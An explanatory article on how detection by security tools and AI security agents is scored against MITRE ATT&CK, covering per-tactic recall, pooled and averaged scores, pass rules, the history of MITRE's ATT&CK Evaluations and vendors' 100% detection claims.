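# Per-tactic minimum scores and aggregate scores in judging AI security agents against MITRE ATT&amp;CK

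## ATT&amp;CK, detection scores and pass rules: the basics

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of what attackers do when they break into computer networks and move around inside them. MITRE, the American non-profit research organization that maintains it, groups these actions by the attacker's immediate aim, such as stealing passwords or copying data out, and calls each aim a tactic. Security teams, software vendors and researchers report, tactic by tactic, how much of an attack a tool detects, and researchers now score AI agents the same way.

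An organisation may have to decide whether to deploy an agent that finds most of the malicious activity in a test but misses most of what falls under one tactic. A single total can almost hide this gap, but under a rule that sets a minimum for every tactic, the gap is grounds for rejecting the agent. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) requires agents that work unsupervised to find at least half of the malicious events under every tactic.

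### From tactic to procedure

MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013 for an internal research project called FMX. According to Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) in *MITRE ATT&CK*, FMX gave researchers a heavily monitored part of MITRE's corporate network. One team imitated known attackers there, and another searched the recorded system activity (the telemetry) for traces of them. Both teams needed a common list of attacker behaviour, and MITRE measured the project's success mainly by how much of that behaviour the defenders detected. ATT&CK was therefore intended partly for scoring detection even before MITRE made it public. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The October 2026 version for company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). Many older works count 14 tactics because MITRE split Defense Evasion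 in two only in April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026).

MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines ATT&CK's four levels. A tactic is the "why" of an action, or the attacker's aim. A technique is the "how", a general way of reaching that aim, and a sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique. A procedure is one concrete way an attacker carries out a technique.

An attack on a Polish heat and power plant in 2025 shows how the levels fit together. The plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. On 29 December attackers tried to destroy the data on its computers, after months in which intruders had explored the network and stolen from it. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by one of the country's national incident-response teams, reconstructs what they did, and MITRE's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026) matches the actions to ATT&CK techniques. (CERT Polska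 could not fully confirm that the same group was behind the activity early and late in the year. MITRE's entry treats it as one campaign.) Four of the actions, under four tactics:

| Tactic | Technique | Procedure at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Command and Scripting Interpreter | Running Windows commands on many machines through PsExec, a remote-administration tool |
| Discovery | Process Discovery | Listing the running programs with the built-in command tasklist |
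| Credential Access | OS Credential Dumping | Copying the memory of the Windows login process to a file |
| Exfiltration | Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol | Trying to send a compressed archive of stolen data to an outside server with PowerShell |

Credential theft can be described at all four levels. The tactic is Credential Access, and the technique is OS Credential Dumping, which means copying login secrets out of the operating system. The sub-technique is LSASS Memory. LSASS is the Windows process that handles logins, and according to MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2020), it keeps credential material in memory after a user has logged on. The procedure is the particular act. Here, the intruders wrote that memory to a file on a workstation, from which they could try to crack passwords or reuse the stored hashes. Among other groups that obtained the same secrets, MITRE lists a few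 that used the ordinary Windows Task Manager, more that ran a utility called ProcDump, and a great many that used Mimikatz, a tool made for this purpose. A detector that recognises Mimikatz by name may therefore miss a theft that uses Task Manager.

Two features of the catalogue complicate scoring by tactic. First, MITRE describes the tactics as unordered and notes that a single intrusion may not include them all. Second, the tactics can overlap. Strom and colleagues treat them as tags, so one technique can carry several, and one procedure can involve several techniques at once. At the Polish plant, the intruders ran a single command line that listed the running programs, the network connections and the contents of users' folders. MITRE files parts of it under separate Discovery techniques, and running it through the Windows command shell is an Execution technique. Anyone scoring a tool by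 tactic has to decide which tactic such an event counts toward, and whether it counts once or twice.

### Who does the detecting

The people who look for such activity usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. One of their main tools is endpoint detection and response (EDR). A White House (2021) memorandum on federal networks described EDR as continuous monitoring of individual devices, such as workstations, phones and servers, with automated analysis and response. The EDR product at the plant in Poland raised an alert on a likely attempt to dump LSASS memory months before the destructive attack. In December it stopped the attackers' data-destroying program on more than 100 machines, after ordinary antivirus software had failed to recognise the file. The EDR product was monitoring decoy files and detected the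 program when it began to alter them.

Most EDR detection still relies on rules that an analyst writes in advance. Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) examined the rules of several products in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* One of their example rules looks for a Windows utility running with a command that clears event logs, and excludes a few patterns that legitimate software commonly produces. The vendor labels the rule with the ATT&CK technique Indicator Removal, so that an analyst who receives the alert can see what the attacker was probably trying to do. Vendors also use these labels in advertising, along with their results in ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE's programme of product tests.

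An AI security agent is a language model that uses tools to investigate security data over many steps, so it works more like an analyst than like a detection rule. In the benchmark by Chona and colleagues, the agent receives a database of raw Windows event logs and no hint of where to look. It writes a query, reads the result, writes another query, and flags the times of the events it judges malicious. SOC analysts call this threat hunting, which means searching for an attack without an alert to start from. *CTI-REALM*, by Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, tests another part of the job, which is turning threat reports into working detection rules.

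### Recall, precision and the ways to add them up

A test of any of these tools needs a log in which the testers already know which events are malicious. Recall is the share of the malicious events that the tool found. Precision is the share of the events it flagged that really were malicious:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{malicious events found}}{\text{all malicious events}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{malicious events found}}{\text{all events flagged}}$$

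Neither recall nor precision means much alone. An agent that flagged every record would have 100% recall on every tactic but precision close to zero, while an agent that correctly flagged a single event would have perfect precision but almost no recall. Recall is also easier to split by tactic, because a false alarm concerns a harmless event, which has no attacker's aim behind it. An evaluator can assign false alarms to tactics only if the agent states which tactic it suspects.

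To split recall, write $M_t$ for the number of malicious events under tactic $t$ and $F_t$ for the number of those that the agent found. Its recall on that tactic is

$$r_t = \frac{F_t}{M_t}$$

With $K$ tactics in the test there are then $K$ such figures, and several ways to make one figure of them. Pooled recall ignores the tactics and counts events:

$$R_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_t F_t}{\sum_t M_t}$$

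The tactic average is the plain mean of the recalls:

$$R_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_t r_t$$

A per-tactic minimum looks only at the weakest tactic. With a threshold $\theta$, the agent passes if

$$\min_t r_t \ge \theta$$

In a hypothetical test, two agents have searched the same log for 200 malicious events, each of which falls under exactly one of four tactics.

| | Malicious events | Agent A finds | Agent A's recall | Agent B finds | Agent B's recall |
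|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 100 | 90 | 90% | 55 | 55% |
| Discovery | 60 | 54 | 90% | 33 | 55% |
| Credential Access | 30 | 12 | 40% | 17 | 56.7% |
| Exfiltration | 10 | 0 | 0% | 6 | 60% |
| **Pooled recall** | 200 | 156 | **78%** | 111 | **55.5%** |
| **Tactic average** | | | **55%** | | **56.7%** |
| **Lowest tactic** | | | **0%** | | **55%** |

On pooled recall Agent A wins easily: it finds 45 more malicious events than Agent B. The tactic average is nearly a tie, with B slightly ahead. On the lowest tactic B is far in front, since A finds nothing at all under Exfiltration. If the pass mark is 50% on every tactic, only B passes. (The table contains no false alarms, so it leaves precision open. If A had flagged 312 events to find its 156, its precision would be 50% and every figure in the table would stay the same.)

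The results differ because the two averages weight the tactics differently. When every event has one tactic, pooled recall is itself an average of the tactic recalls, in which each tactic's weight is its share of the malicious events:

$$R_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_t \frac{M_t}{M}\, r_t, \qquad M = \sum_t M_t$$

In the example, the weights are 50% for Execution, 30% for Discovery, 15% for Credential Access and 5% for Exfiltration. Agent A's 78% is made up of 45 points from Execution, 27 from Discovery, 6 from Credential Access and none from Exfiltration. The tactic average weights each of the four tactics at 25%.

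Text classification, where programs sort documents by topic, uses the same two measures under other names. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of text classification* calls pooling "microaveraging" and the plain mean over categories "macroaveraging", and says that the pooled figure mostly measures performance on the large categories. The two figures can differ widely. In a standard collection of Reuters news articles, the largest topic had 1,087 test documents and the tenth largest only 56. On this collection, a simple classifier called Naive Bayes had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 80% pooled over 90 topics and 47% as a plain mean. A stronger method scored 89% and 60%. Both methods did worse on the rare topics, which the pooled figures largely don't reflect.

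In pooled recall, a tactic's weight is its share of the logged events, which depends on which attacks the testers chose to run and how many log records each action leaves. Dumping LSASS memory, for example, may leave one record when a program opens the process and another when it writes the file. A tactic can therefore weigh heavily because its techniques produce many records. Equal weights don't measure danger either, because they depend on where MITRE drew the lines between tactics. Splitting one tactic into two would count the same behaviour twice.

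### Compensatory and conjunctive rules

Scores rank agents, but deciding whether to deploy one requires a pass rule. Examiners have long had to choose between two kinds. Onishi et al. (2018) give the example of a doctors' certification examination that tests medical knowledge, history-taking and physical examination, and communication. Under a compensatory rule, a candidate's excellent knowledge can make up for weak communication, whereas a noncompensatory rule, also commonly called conjunctive, requires a pass in each part. The *Cut Scores Primer* from ETS, an American testing organisation, lists this choice among the issues to consider when setting a pass mark. The two can also be mixed. According to the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Guidance for standard setting*, medical examiners tend to favour "partially compensatory" standards, which require a total above the pass mark and something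 more.

In detection, a threshold on pooled recall or on the tactic average is a compensatory rule, while a per-tactic minimum is a conjunctive rule. A conjunctive rule can set a different threshold for each tactic, but the per-tactic minimum uses the same threshold for all of them.

At the same threshold, the conjunctive rule is always at least as strict as the compensatory rules, because an average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it. An agent with at least 50% on every tactic therefore also has at least 50% pooled recall and a tactic average of at least 50%. The reverse does not hold. At 50%, Agent A passes both compensatory rules but fails the minimum. The rules can also have different thresholds. If the rule required 60% pooled recall, A would pass and B would fail. Neither would pass a rule that required 60% on the tactic average or on every tactic.

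Under pooled recall, every event in the example is worth half a percentage point, whatever its tactic. A's complete failure on Exfiltration therefore lowers its score by 5 points, which it could recover by finding ten more events in other tactics. Under the tactic average, the same failure lowers its score by 25 points. An Exfiltration event is worth 2.5 points and an Execution event a quarter of a point, so A can still compensate, but it needs ten more Execution events to make up for each Exfiltration event it misses.

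Under a per-tactic minimum, extra detections in one tactic can't make up for missed detections in another. Agent A could find the 10 Execution events and 6 Discovery events it missed, raising its pooled recall from 78% to 86%, and still fail. To pass at a 50% minimum, it would need to find 3 more Credential Access events and 5 more Exfiltration events, which would raise its pooled recall to only 82%.

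## What counts as a detection in MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations

Calculating recall requires classifying each malicious event as found or missed, which is hard with commercial products. A product may record the attacker's command without raising an alarm. It may also raise an alarm that doesn't indicate what the attacker was doing, or raise the right alarm too late to help. MITRE has had to classify such cases in its ATT&CK Evaluations since 2018, and it has changed its criteria several times.

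The best-known tests are the Enterprise rounds, which cover products for company networks, mostly EDR. Vendors volunteer their products, MITRE attacks a mock company that runs them, and anyone can read the results.

### How a round works

Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, which MITRE published, describes how three teams prepare an evaluation. Intelligence analysts first review public threat reports, malware samples and alerts, choose one or more attacker groups to imitate, and break down each group's tools and habits into ATT&CK techniques. A second team builds the victim network and the attack tools. A third examines the traces the attack leaves and works out what a product should detect, and from which data.

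MITRE announces the attacker in advance, and Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) compares the evaluations to an open-book exam. But Lex Crumpton, the programme's technical lead at MITRE, told the news site Dark Reading that vendors receive a document setting out the scope and do not know which of the techniques in it MITRE will use.

MITRE divides each attack into steps, which are stages of the intrusion, and each step into sub-steps, which are single actions. It labels every sub-step with an ATT&CK technique. The 2025 round had two attacks. One imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks employees into giving up their logins, and had 7 steps and 62 sub-steps. The other imitated Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group, and had 9 steps and 28 sub-steps.

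*Game of clones* (Thompson and McIntyre, 2025) describes both attacks from the perspective of Sophos, a security company that took part. In the Scattered Spider attack, MITRE's testers emailed an employee a link to a fake login page, where they captured a password and the cookies that keep a user logged in. They used these to connect to a company machine and ran six short commands, including `whoami`, which returns the current user's name, and `nltest /domain_trusts`, which lists the other Windows domains that the network trusts. The testers then moved into the company's Amazon cloud account, created a new administrator there, searched for stored passwords, and copied files to their own storage. Legitimate administrators in the same scenario also ran several of the six commands, so a product could not treat the commands alone as proof of an attack.

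In the detection test, the attack runs to the end whether or not the product notices it. A separate protection test lets the product block the attack. MITRE records a detection category for each sub-step, and the *ATT&CK Evaluations Enterprise Guide* (2022), from MITRE Engenuity, the MITRE subsidiary that then ran the programme, directs readers to a screenshot of the product as evidence. *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, from Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, explains that the 2024 tests took several days per vendor. The detection test came first. The vendor then had a day to change the product's configuration, such as by adding detection rules, collecting more telemetry or altering the user interface, and MITRE could repeat parts of the attack. The protection test came last.

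### One sub-step, five possible results

*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed all the results from the first four rounds, about 16,400 detections by products from 37 vendors. By the 2022 round, MITRE had five detection categories, plus "not applicable" for systems on which the product had no sensor. The command `nltest /domain_trusts` can illustrate them. ATT&CK lists it under Domain Trust Discovery, a technique of the Discovery tactic.

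| What a product might show | Category in 2022 | Recorded? | Alert? | Technique named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that meets MITRE's criterion | None | No | No | No |
| A log record of the command | Telemetry | Yes | No | No |
| An alert that the command is suspicious | General | Yes | Yes | No |
| An alert labelled "Discovery" | Tactic | Yes | Yes | No |
| An alert labelled "Domain Trust Discovery" | Technique | Yes | Yes | Yes |

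MITRE summarized the table's third and fourth columns with two measures. Visibility was the number of sub-steps with at least telemetry, and analytic coverage was the number with a General, Tactic or Technique detection. A plain log record of `nltest` therefore counted toward visibility but not analytic coverage. An evaluator who required the technique to be named would not have counted even the alert labelled "Discovery".

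In *MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK®Evaluationsの活用方法と注意点* (2022), a Japanese guide to the results, the vendor Trend Micro warns that "None" means only that whatever the product showed fell short of MITRE's criterion for that sub-step. The product may still have detected something.

MITRE's testers also had to judge how a product presented its findings. NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company, quotes the definitions from the early rounds. Under these, a record of a command tagged "Process created" was only telemetry, because the tag added nothing an analyst couldn't see in the record. To count as an alert for general suspicious behaviour, a detection needed more complex logic than a simple rule that prints its own name, and the product had to visibly mark it as an alert, for example with an icon. Two products with the same underlying data could therefore be placed in different categories, and a vendor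 might improve a result by changing the interface on the configuration day, without detecting anything new.

MITRE can qualify a detection with two labels, which it calls modifiers. "Delayed" means the alert appeared long after the action, and "configuration change" means it appeared only after the vendor had adjusted the product during the test. The blog reply-to-all (2019) reproduces MITRE's 2018 notes on a command that reads the Windows registry, where the system keeps its settings. For one product, MITRE recorded telemetry and a delayed alert for general behaviour. The evidence for the alert included an email from OverWatch, CrowdStrike's team of human analysts. MITRE accepted the analysts' work as a detection and marked it as delayed.

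The modifiers for delayed detections and configuration changes did not affect MITRE's summary figures. Shen and colleagues point out that a product whose alerts were all late, or all depended on a configuration change, got the same totals as one that raised every alert promptly and without such a change. They propose a separate "quality" score, the share of recorded sub-steps with neither modifier.

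They also propose a "confidence" score, which gives partial credit for less informative detections. It awards 4 points for a Technique detection, 3 for Tactic, 2 for General and 1 for Telemetry, and divides the sum by the highest total possible:

$$C = \frac{4D_{\text{technique}} + 3D_{\text{tactic}} + 2D_{\text{general}} + D_{\text{telemetry}}}{4D_{\text{visible}}}$$

Each $D$ in the numerator is the number of detections in that category, and $D_{\text{visible}}$ is the number of sub-steps with at least telemetry. A product that only logs the attack gets 25%, and one that raises a General alert on every sub-step gets 50%. Shen and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and say that better data could improve them. A bigger weakness is that the denominator leaves out the sub-steps the product missed. A product that recorded only one sub-step of the attack and named its technique would have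 100% confidence. Because the score measures only how informative the detections are, it has to be read alongside visibility, which shows how many there were.

### Changes in scoring from 2018 to 2025

| Round | Attackers imitated | Vendors |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | APT3 | 12 |
| 2019 | APT29 | 21 |
| 2020 | Carbanak and FIN7 | 29 |
| 2022 | Wizard Spider and Sandworm | 30 |
| 2023 | Turla | 29 |
| 2024 | CL0P, LockBit and North Korean groups | 19 |
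| 2025 | Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda | 11 |

(The vendor numbers come from Shen and colleagues up to 2022 and from Techzine after that.)

The first round had six categories: None and Telemetry, which later rounds kept, plus Indicator of Compromise, Enrichment, General Behavior and Specific Behavior. Enrichment meant that the product had added useful information to the data, such as the name of the ATT&CK technique, without raising an alert. MITRE never published a conversion from these categories to the later ones, so 2018 results can't be translated exactly into 2022 terms.

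MITRE also changed how it counted detections. In the Carbanak and FIN7 round, a product could have several detections for one sub-step. MITRE recorded 7,350 detections by 29 products over 174 sub-steps, or about one and a half per product for each sub-step. From 2022 it kept only the most informative detection for each sub-step, and the average fell to just under one. The drop in the raw total between the two rounds, from 7,350 to 3,098, came partly from the new counting rule and partly from a shorter attack.

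MITRE made a larger change in 2024, when it dropped telemetry as a detection category. ESET, a vendor that took part, noted that this raised the threshold for a detection. By 2025 the lowest category was "No detection, potential visibility", as quoted in Murray's *Sophos achieves its best-ever results in the MITRE ATT&CK Enterprise 2025 Evaluation*. The log record of `nltest` that had earned a product credit in 2022 would have counted as a miss in 2025.

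A stricter threshold gives vendors more reason to raise alerts on everything, and some had already done so in earlier rounds. In 2024 MITRE therefore added harmless background activity, counted alerts on it as false positives, and recorded how many alerts each product raised. Forrester's *Go Beyond The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation* reports that one vendor's product raised more than a million alerts over three attacks. Counts of high- or critical-severity alerts alone ranged from under 10 for some vendors to over 5,000 for another. William Booth, who managed the evaluations at MITRE, told the news site CyberScoop that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates.

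Vendors still tuned their products to the test after the 2024 changes. According to Techzine, some chose settings that turned the noise into alerts, which would have overwhelmed a real SOC. Techzine also reports that Forrester had identified a flaw in the scoring. Some results depended on success at an earlier stage, so one missed alert could count as two failures. Two-thirds of the participants in 2024 detected less than half of the attack, whereas the average had been 75% in 2022 and 73% in 2023. Because MITRE had changed the attackers, the noise and the definition of a detection all at once, the drop does not show that the products had got worse.

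In the 2025 round, MITRE attacked cloud infrastructure for the first time and added the Reconnaissance tactic, in which an attacker gathers information to prepare an intrusion. MITRE (2025) announced that it had "rebalanced" detection towards precise alerts with enough context for an analyst to act on. Three categories now counted as analytic coverage. A General detection had to show who did what, when and where. A Tactic detection also had to show why, and a Technique detection had to show both why and how.

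One of the seven protection tests in 2025 consisted entirely of harmless activity. Products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*. In another test, the attacker manipulated the trust between login systems. MITRE dropped that test because even the people who designed the attack could not distinguish the malicious actions from ordinary administration clearly enough to use the results.

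All this makes it risky to compare rounds. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) that each year's test differs too much from the last to serve as a benchmark over time. The range of tactics also varies. Of the three attacks in 2024, the North Korean and CL0P scenarios each covered 7 of the 14 tactics that ATT&CK then had, and LockBit covered 11. A perfect result against CL0P therefore gave a buyer no information about the other 7.

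### How vendors arrive at 100%

After the Carbanak and FIN7 round, CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across all 20 steps of the attack. Shen and colleagues went back to MITRE's data and counted sub-steps. CrowdStrike's product had missed 22 of the 174. Of the 152 that it did record, 88 had raised no alarm, which leaves 64 that had. The same test results thus support at least four percentages:

| What the evaluator counts | CrowdStrike's result | Share |
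|---|---|---|
| Steps, as CrowdStrike counted them | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Sub-steps with at least telemetry | 152 of 174 | 87% |
| Recorded sub-steps that raised an alarm | 64 of 152 | 42% |
| All sub-steps that raised an alarm | 64 of 174 | 37% |

A product can detect 100% of the steps and still miss 22 sub-steps only if a step counts as detected when some of its sub-steps are missed. There is a case for counting this way, since a SOC that receives one good alert per step has 20 chances to respond to an intrusion and may not need an alert for each of the 174 sub-steps. But this isn't what most readers would take "100% detection" to mean. Shen and colleagues found similar gaps between other vendors' claims and the data.

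Leaving steps out of the denominator can also raise a vendor's detection rate. In 2022 ESET had not yet released a Linux version of its detection product, so its test excluded the Linux parts of the attack. ESET's *Hunting down Sandworm and Wizard Spider* reports detection of 15 out of 15 applicable steps, or 100%. ESET explains the exclusion openly, but those 15 steps contained only 90 of the full attack's 109 sub-steps, and a company with Linux servers would have cared about the other 19.

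In 2023, vendors' competing claims depended on which category of detection they counted. According to Techzine, Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100%. CrowdStrike and Microsoft counted any detection, including actions that their products had logged as telemetry without raising an alert. In the terms used in 2022, they were reporting visibility, while Palo Alto Networks was reporting analytic coverage.

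Sophos's claim for 2025 has a stronger basis. Sophos announced "100% detection" and "zero misses" over all 90 sub-steps, a smaller unit than steps, and MITRE no longer counted telemetry as a detection. Sophos reported 86 Technique detections, 1 Tactic, 3 General and no misses, which comes to 98% on the confidence score of Shen and colleagues. But a footnote limits the 100% to the "Configuration Change" run, which repeats the test after the vendor has had a chance to adjust the product. The announcement gives no figure for the first run, which better indicates how the product would handle an attack its makers had not just seen. According to Forrester, Sophos's product was also among those that raised hundreds of alerts in the 2025 scenarios, while CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful. Some of Sophos's alerts had low or medium severity, and an analyst might never see them.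 A buyer can't tell from the 100% whether a product raises hundreds of alerts or a handful.

Forrester warned after the 2024 round that a vendor claiming 100% is probably doing at least one of three things: showing only the favourable results, using settings that would be unrealistic in a real company, or treating the test as a competition rather than a chance to improve the product. It mainly argues that many of the techniques are often harmless. Opening a Unix command shell is an ATT&CK technique, and so is using AppleScript, Apple's automation language, which MITRE used to generate harmless noise in the 2024 test. A product that raised an alert every time it saw one of these techniques would score well on recall but be a nuisance to use.

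Vendors kept making such claims after the warning. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) found several advertising 100% in particular categories, although they no longer declared themselves the outright winners, as some had in earlier years.

Even an honest total over sub-steps can hide a gap under one tactic. In the Carbanak and FIN7 round, the product of the South Korean vendor AhnLab recorded 51.7% of the sub-steps. It hardly monitored the file system, and most of the techniques under Collection and Credential Access were invisible to it, according to Shen and colleagues. With a pass mark of 50% on total visibility, AhnLab would just have passed. With a 50% minimum on every tactic, it would very probably have failed on those two. (Its total visibility rose to 76.1% in the next round.)

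### MITRE's refusal to rank

MITRE publishes the results without naming a winner. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* says there are no "scores, rankings, or ratings" because MITRE works with each vendor separately and looks at how its product approaches detection.

Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* argues for this policy using the example of the technique File and Directory Discovery. In most organisations, ordinary users and programs look through directories all day, so a security team may well want a record of this activity for later investigations but no alert. For that team, Telemetry is the best result and Technique a worse one, although every ranking by analytic coverage would place Technique higher. Another team, with enough staff to handle the alerts, might prefer Technique. Forrester also argues that because the attacks imitate well-known groups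 on the basis of public reports, buyers should expect a product to detect them as a minimum.

Ranking also became harder in practice in the 2025 round because vendors entered whatever combination of products they liked, whereas most had entered an EDR product in earlier years. Trend Micro used modules for endpoint, network and cloud security, and Cyberani used a set of tools from its managed service, in which the vendor's own staff watch the customer's systems. A ranking would have compared products and services that customers buy separately, at different prices.

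These are good reasons against a single league table, but weaker reasons for offering no interpretation at all. Shen and colleagues think the lack of guidance lets vendors distort the results, and the history of the 100% claims supports them. Forrester, which defends the policy, also reports that many practitioners struggle to interpret the data, partly because MITRE has not said which outcomes indicate better performance. MITRE could leave the ranking to others and still specify the unit, the category and the run that any published percentage must use.

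### The vendors who left

Participation fell from about 30 vendors in 2022 and 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. (For 2023, Techzine gives 29 and Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, gives 30.) Only eight vendors entered both of the last two rounds. Eleven left after 2024 and three joined in 2025, including CrowdStrike, which had sat out 2024. The 2024 entrants are listed in *MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluation* (2024) by AMTSO, an association that sets standards for security tests.

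Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks announced their withdrawal in 2025 and gave similar reasons. Microsoft said in June that it wanted to put all its resources into its internal security programme and new products. In September, SentinelOne (2025) praised the evaluations but said it would rather use its engineers elsewhere, and Palo Alto Networks made a similar statement the same day.

Clancy agreed that taking part requires a lot of vendors' time and staff, and added two other reasons. He said that MITRE tries to make the test harder every year and had perhaps gone too far, and that the annual forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives had lapsed. Vishal Santharam of ManageEngine, which was then developing its own EDR product, pointed to the 2024 decision to record alert volumes, which vendors find hard to keep down, and to the unfamiliar cloud attacks in 2025. Igal Gofman,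 a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, which was taking part that year, wrote that the evaluations had turned into "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily on publicity and gaining little real security.

Clancy's view that the test had become too hard is difficult to reconcile with the 2025 average, which was close to 100%. Techzine concluded that a test on which almost everyone does so well is no longer serious. Both may be partly right. The vendors who expected to do badly had the most reason to stay away, and without them the average will be high however hard the test is. The average covers only the 11 vendors who chose to enter, so it doesn't show how well the products of the many others would do.

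MITRE has since tried to win vendors back. MITRE (2026) set up an independent advisory council for ATT&CK in February, and Trifiletti describes forums where vendors and users can help shape the 2026 test and its metrics. At least one company, Field Effect (2026), has announced that it will take part in the 2026 evaluations. Meanwhile, some larger vendors, including Palo Alto Networks, have joined PIVOT, a new test by the British company SE Labs. MITRE released its last two sets of results in the second week of December, and it had not released the 2026 results by the beginning of December 2026.

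MITRE promised "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results" for the 2026 round in *RSAC Conference 2026*, a programme of events that its research centre, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, held in San Francisco in March. The scoring framework is surprising because MITRE had refused for years to give scores, although a common way of scoring need not lead to a ranking. The promise about results may mean that vendors can no longer choose which run to advertise, but MITRE's short notice doesn't spell out the details.

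### What a common score would have to settle

Any such framework has to specify the unit it counts and the lowest detection category it accepts, and either choice can determine which products pass. With a pass mark of 50%, CrowdStrike's product in the Carbanak and FIN7 round would pass if the framework counted steps (100%) or sub-steps with telemetry (87%), but fail if it counted only sub-steps with an alarm (37%).

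Splitting results by tactic makes each choice matter more because there are fewer actions to count. At the discovery stage of the Mustang Panda attack, MITRE's testers ran just three commands: two that show the computer's network connections and settings, and one that scans for other machines. Suppose these were the only Discovery sub-steps in a test, and a product raised an alert on the scan but only logged the other two. Its recall on Discovery would be 100% if telemetry counts as a detection and 33% if it doesn't.

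In both parts of the Mustang Panda attack, the testers packed up files with WinRAR and sent them out with the transfer tool curl. Thompson and McIntyre could not explain why MITRE tested this twice, since the malware it was imitating in the second part can collect and send files by itself. A product that recognises this combination gets credit twice under both Collection and Exfiltration, but may still miss an attacker who steals files without using either program.

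The benchmark by Chona and colleagues scores individual log events, which are smaller than MITRE's sub-steps. An agent gets credit for flagging an event as malicious, which is closest to a General detection in MITRE's terms. Retrieving the event in a query earns no credit, just as telemetry has earned none in MITRE's evaluations since 2024.

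## What coverage of a tactic means

Chona and colleagues measure recall. Vendors and security teams often report coverage instead, the share of ATT&CK's tactics or techniques for which they have some detection. Virkud and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked.

"Coverage" can mean at least three things. A vendor who says its product covers OS Credential Dumping may mean only that one of its detection rules has that label. It may mean that a tester copied the LSASS memory with Mimikatz and the product raised an alert. Or it may mean that the product would catch most of the ways real attackers steal credentials, including with Task Manager and ProcDump.

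The weakest coverage claim is the one about labels. Virkud and colleagues explain in conference slides that "90% coverage of ATT&CK" means having at least one rule for 90% of the techniques. The figure doesn't measure how many procedures those rules would catch. Staff at a cyber-risk assessment company told the researchers that customers nonetheless read 90% coverage as "90% secure" and often chose products based on it.

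A successful test is better evidence, but only about the procedure the tester used. NetSPI, which sells simulated attacks, criticises people who treat catching one procedure in MITRE's product tests as covering a whole technique or tactic. It recommends running many procedures for each technique and recording how far the defenders got with each one, from logging it to responding. Even then, it says, defenders can often only approximate their coverage of the technique.

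MITRE's *Get Started* similarly advises users not to treat a technique as covered after finding one way an attacker performs it, because most techniques have several. It also advises them not to aim for 100% coverage. ATT&CK contains only behaviour that someone has already observed, so a defender with a rule for every entry could still miss new behaviour.

A defender needs a list of the variants to support the strongest claim. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid 2026* (2026) catalogues distinct ways to perform ATT&CK techniques and the system activity each requires. Its calculator uses the text of a team's detection rules to work out which of these variants they would detect, so it can't check whether the logs the rules depend on are arriving.

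(Some authors use the word more loosely still. According to Forrester's *The MITRE ATT&CK Framework Is Not A Bingo Card*, the firm's guide to the ATT&CK Evaluations used "coverage" for visibility, as an upper limit on what a product might detect.)

### What vendors' rules cover

Virkud and colleagues measured the weakest kind of coverage in products on the market. In October 2022 they gathered the rules of Carbon Black, an EDR product, and of Splunk and Elastic, two systems that collect and search logs from across a company (SIEMs). They excluded rules without ATT&CK labels and rules that the vendors had retired or not finished, which left 2,251. For each product, they counted the tactics and techniques that had at least one rule. They used version 11 of ATT&CK, which had 14 tactics and 191 techniques.

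| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled rules | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Tactics with a rule | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Techniques with a rule | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Tactics with a high-risk rule | no risk score | 13 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Techniques with a high-risk rule | no risk score | 25% | 26% |

Vendors assign the risk scores, which combine the damage an attack could do with the likelihood that an alert is genuine. Analysts will probably look at low-scoring alerts last. Without the low- and medium-risk rules, Splunk and Elastic cover about half as many techniques. Carbon Black scores only severity, meaning the possible damage, and its coverage falls less, from 55% to 46%, when only high-severity rules are counted.

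The same filter hardly affects the tactic figures. Splunk loses half of its techniques but only one tactic, because a single rule is enough to "cover" a tactic with dozens of techniques. A buyer therefore learns very little from a claim to cover 13 of 14 tactics. Technique coverage has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because a technique counts as covered whether it has one rule or many. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, in which attackers run their code through a trusted Windows program, while in each product roughly a tenth of the techniques had exactly one rule.

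The by-tactic figures are more informative:

| Tactic | Techniques in ATT&CK | Covered by all three products | Covered by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 10 | 0% | 40% |
| Resource Development | 7 | 0% | 29% |
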